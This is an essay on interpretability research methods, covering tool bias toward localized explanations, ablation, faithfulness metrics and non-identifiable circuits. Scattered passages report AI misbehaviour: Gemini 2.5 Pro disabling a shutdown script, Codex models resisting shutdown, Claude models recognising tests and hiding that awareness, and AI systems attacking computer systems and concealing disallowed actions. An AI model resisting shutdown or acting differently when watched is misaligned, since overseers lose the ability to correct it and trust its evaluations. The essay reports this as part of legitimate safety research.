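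Counts of researchers don't help much either. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full-time, but they may be testing quite different hypotheses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considered whether too many researchers were trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, but found this "pretty hard to tell" (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

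Counting papers by hypothesis instead of by method could settle the matter. Two people would read each paper's introduction with the names of tools removed. They would record the paper's explanatory object, such as a neuron, a circuit or a training history, and whether the paper set out to test a localized explanation, a distributed one or both. They would record the result separately, since a paper can test a distributed explanation and reject it.

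TransformerLens gained support for different models at different times, so the readers could then compare models that gained support with models that didn't. Suppose localized hypotheses rise from 50% to 65% of papers on models that gain support, and from 50% to 55% of papers on models that don't. The extra 10 points would be an estimate of the library's effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful, because the maintainers probably added popular models first. Published papers also leave out abandoned projects, so research groups would have to list everything they had started.

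### What do researchers say about their choices?

The closest thing to an experiment is a set of interviews in which Labarta and colleagues asked eight practitioners to correct an image model's errors. Seven suppressed features they suspected of causing the error, and only two tried strengthening features that favoured the right answer. The software ranked features by how much they contributed to the wrong answer, which Labarta and colleagues think may have guided people toward suppression.

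The tool plausibly influenced which test people ran, but everyone saw the same ranking, so we don't know what they would have done with a different one. Suppressing the apparent cause is also a natural way to fix an error, so they might have tried it anyway. A follow-up study could easily give half the participants a list ranked by contribution to the right answer and compare the two groups.

Researchers' own accounts differ. In a fellowship proposal, *Towards a new paradigm for interpretability*, Hanna says that the most robust techniques are brittle and difficult to use, so researchers rely on less reliable ones. Hanna was proposing to improve the techniques, which gave some reason to stress the problem. Nanda, Engels and colleagues instead see a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, toward "fancy" techniques that are intellectually satisfying, when something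 simpler would often work. Both accounts could be right, since a complicated technique becomes convenient once somebody has released code for it.

The DeepMind researchers also think networks have some legible structure that drives behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that matter for performance too. In their view, the field's successes came from concentrating on the legible structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. Here, what people can understand at all determines which parts of a network get explained, and a better patching library might not change that.

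### Work on the explanations said to be neglected

Vilas and colleagues think researchers neglect the question of what task a behaviour solves, and Biderman and colleagues think they neglect training history. Researchers probably also neglect joint computation by many parts and change over many tokens, because the standard tools handle both badly. They have done some work on all four topics, and what they needed for it differed greatly from topic to topic.

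Work on joint computation has mostly required a good first guess. The studies that ablated heads and MLPs in combination began from known circuits. Gurnee and colleagues traced the character count to many attention heads only after they had found the curve that the heads produce. To study training history, researchers need to train networks or have copies saved during training. Sawant and Krejčí describe work on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Aunt Sally" has already appeared, an induction head helps the model predict "Sally" when it next reads "Aunt". These heads form suddenly during training. To find out why, researchers used clamping, which holds chosen activations fixed while the network is still learning. With it, they divided the mechanism into three smaller circuits. Clamping is an intervention on activations, much like patching, but each experiment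 requires a training run.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a simpler example of a historical explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished network might conclude that the neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture, but the neuron's history explains the mixture. This explanation is about a single neuron, so an explanation can be both historical and localized.

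Cammarata helped propose this pattern of growth in 2021, but he had not yet watched neurons develop over training. That is easier to do now, and he says the pattern has held up everywhere he has looked. This is one researcher's recollection, but it suggests that a hypothesis about how a network develops can go largely untested for years because testing it is inconvenient.

Change over many tokens matters most in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Standard techniques often fail on them because the model picks each token partly at random, and no gradient passes through a random choice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin got around this. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version without reasoning training, on text that the reasoning model had written. At each token they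 measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using a quantity called KL divergence:

KL divergence = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is one model's probability for a given next token, q is the other model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 50%, the base model gives it 5%, and only one other token is possible. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 0.83. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

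Large differences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that reasoning training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack, since the base model could already do the backtracking. Venhoff and Arcuschin tested this idea by letting the base model write and using the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, which they triggered with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They needed two related models and a good idea, and they used steering, one of the convenient tools suspected of influencing which hypotheses are tested, to test an explanation about timing across a long text.

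Researchers may need only prompts to find out what task a behaviour solves. Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that look inside the network take a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the researchers first read its chain of thought. The model seemed confused about how to both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

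That experiment required no access to the model's activations. If researchers do neglect accounts of this kind, the resources needed to test them are a poor explanation, although skill and habit could still play a part. The finding may not apply to other models. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The DeepMind team suspects that coding models tend to seek out anything that looks like a coding puzzle, but could not investigate this because the models are closed.

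### What else could explain a preference for localized hypotheses?

At least four other causes could produce the same preference, and each predicts something that an effect of tools alone would not.

| Possible cause | Observation that would favour it over tools |
|---|---|
| Belief that networks consist of modular parts | Researchers tested localized hypotheses just as often before patching was easy |
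| Demand for control over models | Among people with the same tools, those who want control test more localized hypotheses than those who only want understanding |
| Publication incentives | Localized hypotheses are more common in published papers than among the projects that people started |
| Limited access to large models | People with the same tools test broader hypotheses once they gain access |

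The belief in parts is older than the tools. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradients that train a network. They also inspected every activation and weight in their network and labelled the rules they encoded. Mueller and colleagues call this arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. Later researchers examined single neurons in image models, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* connects that work to the neuron doctrine, the view in neuroscience that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system.

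Researchers have kept this belief despite contrary evidence. The same review concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, partly because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers gave up on those parts and looked for others, and the review's outline of reverse engineering still begins with breaking the network into simpler parts.

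Tools may still have strengthened the preference. Mueller and colleagues say that much of the work of the 2010s looked for general patterns in how a model responds to kinds of input, while current work prioritizes "highly localized and causal explanations". Interventions spread as this change happened, but the models under study and researchers' reasons for studying them changed at the same time.

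One of those reasons is the wish to control models. Goodfire's *intentional design* presents interpretability as the key to steering how models learn in training. It is easier to change a behaviour by adjusting one direction than a hundred interacting heads, so a company with this aim would have reason to look for localized explanations even if every experiment took the same effort. Linguists who use language models to study language would make a good comparison group, because they can use the same methods without needing to control anything.

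The argument that publication incentives influence which hypotheses are tested is mostly guesswork. A circuit with named parts makes for a clear diagram and claim, which probably helps with reviewers, but nobody seems to have compared published papers with abandoned projects to check.

The evidence that access to models affects which hypotheses are tested is a little stronger. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic can examine the largest models and their training records, and they have moved toward questions about hidden goals, deception and whether a model detects that it is being tested. Outsiders with the same patching code can't study most of these questions in the same models. However, the company teams also have a stronger interest in controlling models, so their example doesn't show whether access or that interest caused the move.

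### What happened when the tools changed?

In the 1990s, researchers often tried to extract explicit rules from neural networks. According to Mueller and colleagues, this stopped working as networks grew, and by the early 2010s the prominent methods were fast ones that scaled, such as maps of which parts of an image most affected the output. The hypotheses also changed, from ones about the rules a network contains to ones about the inputs it responds to. Feasibility clearly influenced what people tested, but the size of the models forced the change, not a convenient new tool.

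Sparse autoencoders are a more recent test case. Researchers adopted them largely because of a theory called superposition, which holds that when a network has too few neurons, unrelated concepts share the same ones. If so, studying neurons directly won't work, and researchers must first separate the concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, agree that the apparent complexity of neurons led much of the field to learned features. On this account, the theory came before the tool, as Parker found in neuroscience.

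Cammarata now thinks poor tools and a misread example made the theory look stronger than it was. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image network, in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed later neurons recovered it, but he now says none do, and he knows of no other published example. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in versions he trained with more modern designs.

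Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons as interpretable. These figures come from different models, tools and definitions, and he warns that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds. But if he is even roughly right, weak tools helped lead much of the field to explain models in terms of the wrong units for several years. Researchers moved from neurons to learned features, and some are now returning to neurons, but they were looking for separable parts throughout.

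Sparse autoencoders also led researchers to hypotheses that nobody had planned to test, so a convenient tool can widen the range of hypotheses as well as narrow it. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study hallucinations when they came across some features that activated only for people or things the model could recall facts about, and others that activated only for those it couldn't. Steering with these features caused the model to hallucinate or refuse to answer.

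Some researchers also moved away from sparse autoencoders despite their popularity. Nanda, Engels and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. That measure taught the team little about whether the features were useful. They learned more from practical tests, such as whether classifiers built from the features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. The classifiers mostly did not, and the team cut back its work on the method.

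Tools that translate activations into text change the questions researchers ask more than sparse autoencoders did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the original activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

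A hypothesis of this kind is about what an internal state contains, not which component represents the belief or how the network arrived at it. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They recommend the tool partly as "a convenient interface", the quality that worries critics of patching. Other tools for reading activations are also becoming easier to use. The J++ lens, announced in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), lists the concepts a model represents at a given layer, and researchers can substitute it directly for an earlier lens.

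Anthropic has since shifted its research priorities in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

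This is unusually direct evidence that tractability influences what a major laboratory studies. But Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and researchers need to find out why. The need and the tools arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

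DeepMind and, a year later, Anthropic both moved away from finding individual parts of models. If convenience always favoured localized explanations, they should have put more effort into that work. Convenience seems to favour whichever hypotheses are easiest to test with the tools of the time, and for patching those happened to be hypotheses about single components.

### Is it a mistake to choose tractable questions?

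Nanda, Engels and colleagues think researchers should choose tractable questions more often. They recommend picking a task where success can be measured and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought. They say researchers should normally move on if two weeks of open-ended exploration produce nothing testable.

Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The researchers understood very little of the mechanism, but they had repaired a test that Anthropic needed before releasing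 the model. It is reasonable for researchers whose goal is control to look for things they can control.

Localized hypotheses are also easy to refute. The claim that a single direction controls refusal predicts that a model will answer harmful requests once that direction is removed, and anyone with the weights can test this. The claim that many parts jointly produce refusal rules out almost nothing until somebody names the parts. Later work can also build on simple claims. Hase and colleagues needed only eleven months to show that tracing a fact did not reveal where to edit it, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues could correct details of the John and Mary circuit because the original claims were specific.

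Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects in a comment on the DeepMind statement that this way of choosing problems steers people away from important discoveries. He argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less if they had considered only work likely to produce useful results within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity-driven research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. Ngo and the team disagree mainly about how much of this research there should be, which is hard to settle because nobody knows how much there is now.

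A stronger answer builds on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, in which Gao (2025) defends trying to understand networks fully and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on the post doubts that anyone could hold a full understanding of such a detailed system, but a much smaller piece of understanding would have helped with Sonnet 4.5.

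The 8% could mean that the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or that the vector contained something related to misbehaviour, so that steering produced the behaviour it seemed to uncover. Nanda, Engels and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they don't believe it happened. They also report that several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it more likely to commit blackmail in the test scenario. Vectors that did equally well on the measurable task therefore led to different conclusions about how the model would behave. To choose between these conclusions, researchers need to know what else each vector changes inside the network, which they can't learn from its success at the task.

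## How can a study keep the tool from deciding the answer?

Researchers can learn what results a tool tends to produce by trying it on a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip and worked out how its transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly.

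### Disabling a chip's transistors one at a time

Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, which has 3,510 transistors. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
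| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to one more than the total, but this doesn't affect the argument. Each of the 186 transistors that mattered for just one game helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding binary digits, that any program might use. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong. A different selection of games would probably have produced a different list of transistors.

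The chip does consist of modules, including an arithmetic unit and registers that hold numbers. The experiment's error was to pick out parts of the wrong size and suggest the wrong functions for them, rather than to make a distributed system look local.

Complete access did not prevent the mistake. Jonas and Kording knew every connection in the chip and could record every transistor at every moment, but such a record does not explain what the transistors compute together. They found five transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five is directly related to it. With another method, they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them reveals little about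 how the chip runs a program.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that disabling a transistor would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because the experiment would have tested one function instead of a whole game. It also suggests that a theory would have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Interpretability researchers already isolate functions to some extent by using narrow tasks, such as predicting the right name in a sentence about John and Mary, but a model does many things at once even when it reads a single sentence.

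### Transformers with known mechanisms

Interpretability researchers have test systems of their own, including small transformers compiled from written programs and InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to carry out known computations in known places. Other benchmarks use ordinary models and score circuits by faithfulness, which is how well a circuit performs when the rest of the model is ablated.

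Automated methods do fairly well on such tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how ACDC, which removes connections step by step, recovered all five types of component in a published GPT-2 small circuit for comparing years. It kept 68 of 32,000 connections. On the MIB benchmark, the strongest automated method is generally EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. But edge pruning, which adjusts all the connections together, found equally faithful circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many connections. We can't tell from faithfulness alone which of these circuits the model uses.

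Faithfulness can also favour the wrong circuit, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They took published circuits and swapped some of their parts for others, keeping all the candidates for a task the same size. They scored each candidate's faithfulness by the KL divergence between its predictions and the intact model's. Then they measured its performance on new prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the intact model. The table shows how often the candidate with the better faithfulness score performed worse on the new prompts, for each way of replacing the activations outside the circuit.

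| Task | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year-comparison task, faithfulness measured by replacing activations with zeros identified the better circuit no more reliably than chance. On one InterpBench task, it scored the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons that involved the known mechanism. When this happened, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the intact model 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average. Among circuits that four discovery methods produced for the tasks in the table, faithfulness was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

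Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the unusual inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it changes. Some circuits tolerate these inputs better than others, whether or not they match the model's normal mechanism. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong preferences reversed. Because they chose those cases, the result shows that the cause is real but not how common it is. The first column of the table also has a built-in advantage, because the test on new prompts used activations from other prompts too.

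A researcher who tries only one kind of ablation can't know whether the result depends on it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that the choice of what replaces the ablated activations can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The paper describes a software toolkit that reports several checks instead of a single score.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which its authors have since revised, proposes an equivalent of scanning a dead fish. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then calculate

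p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one. Many of these comparisons need no retraining, and some take a forward pass or less.

The paper applied this test to probes, which could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer of BERT far more accurately than guessing. But they were not reliably more accurate at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers reliably beat those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since the input word vectors already carry much of it and random layers can preserve it. The test therefore separates what the network has computed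 from what was already in its input.

The result for geography was more favourable. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the starting vectors alone. After the last layer, it explained about 38% in copies with random layers and reliably more in the trained model. So the model develops some representation of location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

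The tool can also decide the answer in an intervention study. To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. This relation is called causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple algorithm for the John and Mary task. The algorithm's only internal variable records whether the first or the second name belongs to the giver. The experimenter takes this variable's value from another sentence and sets it in both the algorithm and the network. If the map is right, both should then choose the same name.

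With a linear map, a Pythia model with 410 million weights agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm only once the model had finished training. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, they agreed almost perfectly at every stage, even when the model's weights were random. The model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, so a sufficiently powerful map can evidently make a network appear to contain an algorithm that it has not learned.

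Sutter and colleagues also proved that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

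The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result, in which a researcher can find almost any algorithm in a network, but it assumes that networks represent variables along straight directions. The curves for days and character counts are reasons to doubt that, and a study limited to linear maps will miss variables that a network stores in another form.

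### Many explanations can fit equally well

An explanation is non-identifiable if the evidence can't distinguish it from its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how severe this problem can be in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which they trained to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit by itself, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly.

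They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fitted their activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid labellings on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under intervention. This produced 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Altogether they had more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other.

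Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but adding tasks beyond the fourth did not reliably lower it further. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Thousands of varied prompts might rule out many more candidate explanations of a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

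*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the simplest example, an OR mechanism whose two parts, A and B, both copy the input. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If researchers force A on while the input is off, the real output switches on, but the circuit with only B predicts that it will stay off. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both parts. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

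These tools can therefore be too permissive as well as biased toward localized explanations, and the two faults can reinforce each other. If thousands of circuits fit and the software returns a single small one, the reader sees a localized explanation and never learns about the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, or at least saying that others exist.

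### What is easier in a network than in a brain

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that neurons can respond differently even in identical experiments, and that neuroscientists face technical and ethical limits on what they can observe and change. An open network gives the same activations whenever it processes the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers can record all of these activations and edit any of them.

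This removes some of the worst problems in brain research. Noise no longer hides weak effects, intervening on one part doesn't disable neighbouring parts, and the network can't rewire itself between experiments. Researchers can also create comparisons that no neuroscientist has, such as a network with the same architecture but random weights, or one trained the same way except for the seed. Randomizing weights takes little computation at any size, but retraining is practical mainly for small models.

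Self-repair, unnatural activations and reverse inference are harder problems, and they can still mislead researchers. Jonas and Kording could repeat their experiments exactly, record everything and control the chip perfectly, but they still could not explain the chip from the effects of disabling its transistors. He et al. suggest that localizing functions may be even harder in artificial networks than in the brain, because if the brain's learning rules act more locally, they may produce more modular structure.

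### Treating the kind of explanation as a hypothesis

In a position paper of November 2026, Hu and colleagues propose that researchers treat their choice of explanatory object, such as a single neuron or a pattern across many, as a hypothesis and also test the levels above and below it. If one neuron responds selectively to something, researchers can test whether the other neurons still carry the information without it. Neuroscientists ran this test on the prefrontal cortex and could still read out what the animal was doing after they excluded the selective neurons. If a pattern spans many neurons, they can test whether a few of those neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

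This is one of six principles. Another is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. Three others concern distinctions that are easy to blur: between the information a network contains and the information it uses, between whether a part matters and what it does, and between what parts do separately and how they work together. To identify what a part does, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

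The last principle is to look for what stays the same across seeds, training stages and model sizes, then reconsider whether the original explanatory object was the right one. They cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, the claim that some head copies the name may be true of many models even if head 9.9 does so in only one. The advice is sensible, but they support it with examples, not with evidence that studies following it reach better conclusions.

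Multilevel analysis starts from the behaviour. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which He and colleagues illustrate with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry when a sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it might use gears or a silicon chip. For the John and Mary task, the computational level is naming the person who receives the drink. The algorithm might be to find the repeated name and copy the other one, and the implementation is whichever components do this.

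He and colleagues warn that work on implementation may follow the most available tools. Early neurophysiologists, for example, studied how single cells responded to simple stimuli because that was what they could measure. Specifying the behaviour first makes the question less dependent on the tool, but researchers may still disagree about what is the model's goal and what is its method. Many image models, for instance, recognise objects mainly by their texture. One researcher might say the model's goal is to recognise objects and texture is its method, while another might say its goal is to recognise textures.

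The two approaches work well together because multilevel analysis can specify the behaviour to be explained, and researchers can then test several kinds of explanation against each other.

### One behaviour, three competing accounts

Suppose a model with 144 attention heads solves a task like John and Mary, and the right name's logit is 4.0 higher than the wrong one's on average. The figures below are invented, and each account is as simple as possible:

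- Local: head A supplies the whole 4.0.
- Redundant: heads A and B can each supply the whole 4.0, and the lead stays at 4.0 if either is working.
- Distributed: all 144 heads contribute equally, about 0.028 each.

The table shows how much of the lead the model should lose in each experiment.

| Experiment | Local | Redundant | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 4.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Ablate A and B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.06 |
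| Ablate random pairs | 4.0 in 1.4% of pairs, otherwise 0 | 4.0 in one pair out of 10,296, otherwise 0 | 0.06 every time |
| Ablate random sets of 36 heads | 4.0 in 25% of sets, otherwise 0 | 4.0 in 6% of sets, otherwise 0 | 1.0 every time |
| Retrain with new seeds | One dominant head again, perhaps in another place | Two heads again that matter only together | No dominant head or pair |

Ablating A alone separates the local account from the redundant and distributed accounts but barely distinguishes those two from each other. Ablating A and B together does distinguish them, just as silencing both hemispheres revealed what silencing one had missed. Ablating random pairs shows whether the effect is specific to A and B or would occur with any two heads.

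The larger random sets are useful only if researchers report the spread of results, because the local and distributed accounts predict the same average loss. Under the local account, a quarter of the sets contain A, so the average loss is 0.25 × 4.0 = 1.0. That average would come from a mixture of total failures and no effect, while the distributed account predicts a moderate loss every time.

Ablating random sets of heads can also reveal redundancy that ablating pairs would miss. If any one of three heads were enough to produce the behaviour, ablating one or two of them would do nothing. About 1.5% of random sets of 36 would contain all three, so 1,000 sets should include about 15 that abolish the behaviour. Those 15 sets would almost certainly have only the three heads in common. Real data would be messier, because ablating 36 heads does other damage too.

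Strictly speaking, an account of one network does not let us predict anything about another. The retraining experiment tests the stronger claim that training tends to produce a particular organization. Researchers should compare heads by what they do, not by their numbers, because head 9.9 in one network has no special connection to head 9.9 in another. If some seeds produce a dominant head and others a redundant pair, the organization depends partly on chance events in training, which strengthens the case for a historical explanation.

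A study could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the predictions before running any ablations.
2. Build three small networks, one for each account, and check that the procedure can tell them apart.
3. Choose A and B on half of the prompts, patching in both directions, and measure the effects on the other half.
4. Run every ablation twice, once with average activations and once with activations from other prompts.
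5. Score an unrelated task under the same ablations, to see whether a loss is specific to the behaviour.
6. Repeat the experiments on five networks trained from new seeds.

At 100 forward passes per second, ablating every head on 100 prompts takes 2.4 minutes, ablating every pair takes 2.9 hours, and ablating 1,000 random sets takes 17 minutes. Using two kinds of ablation on two tasks quadruples the total, to about 13 hours per model. If each prompt has 20 tokens, retraining one small model on 10 billion tokens uses about 330 times as much computation as all the ablations on that model. A group that can't find public models trained from several seeds may have to leave out the last step.

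Five matching seeds also can't show that nearly all training runs produce a dominant head. Five in a row would do so only 3% of the time if half of all runs did, but 33% of the time if 80% did.

Comparing separate and joint ablations can mistake a counterweight for a backup. Suppose head A adds 3 to the lead and another head, the counterweight, responds by subtracting 1, so the lead is 2. Ablating A removes both contributions and lowers the lead by 2. Ablating only the counterweight raises the lead by 1, and ablating both heads lowers it by 2. The joint loss of 2 is larger than the separate effects combined, a loss of 1, as it would be with a backup. The rise when only the counterweight is ablated suggests that it isn't a backup, but varying the strength of A's signal is a better test.

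Heads may also be the wrong units. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count would look distributed in an experiment on heads but might look local in one on directions. Repeating the study with MLPs and directions would help, but it would take more time and leave many possible directions untested. Real networks may also fall between the three accounts, with one head supplying half the effect and dozens sharing the rest. In that case, the measured losses are more informative than any of the three labels.

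Even a clear result would not show what A computes. If the model fails without A, A might select the name, or it might supply something the model needs for any sentence with two names. To tell which, researchers need to predict how A should behave in other tasks, then test those predictions.
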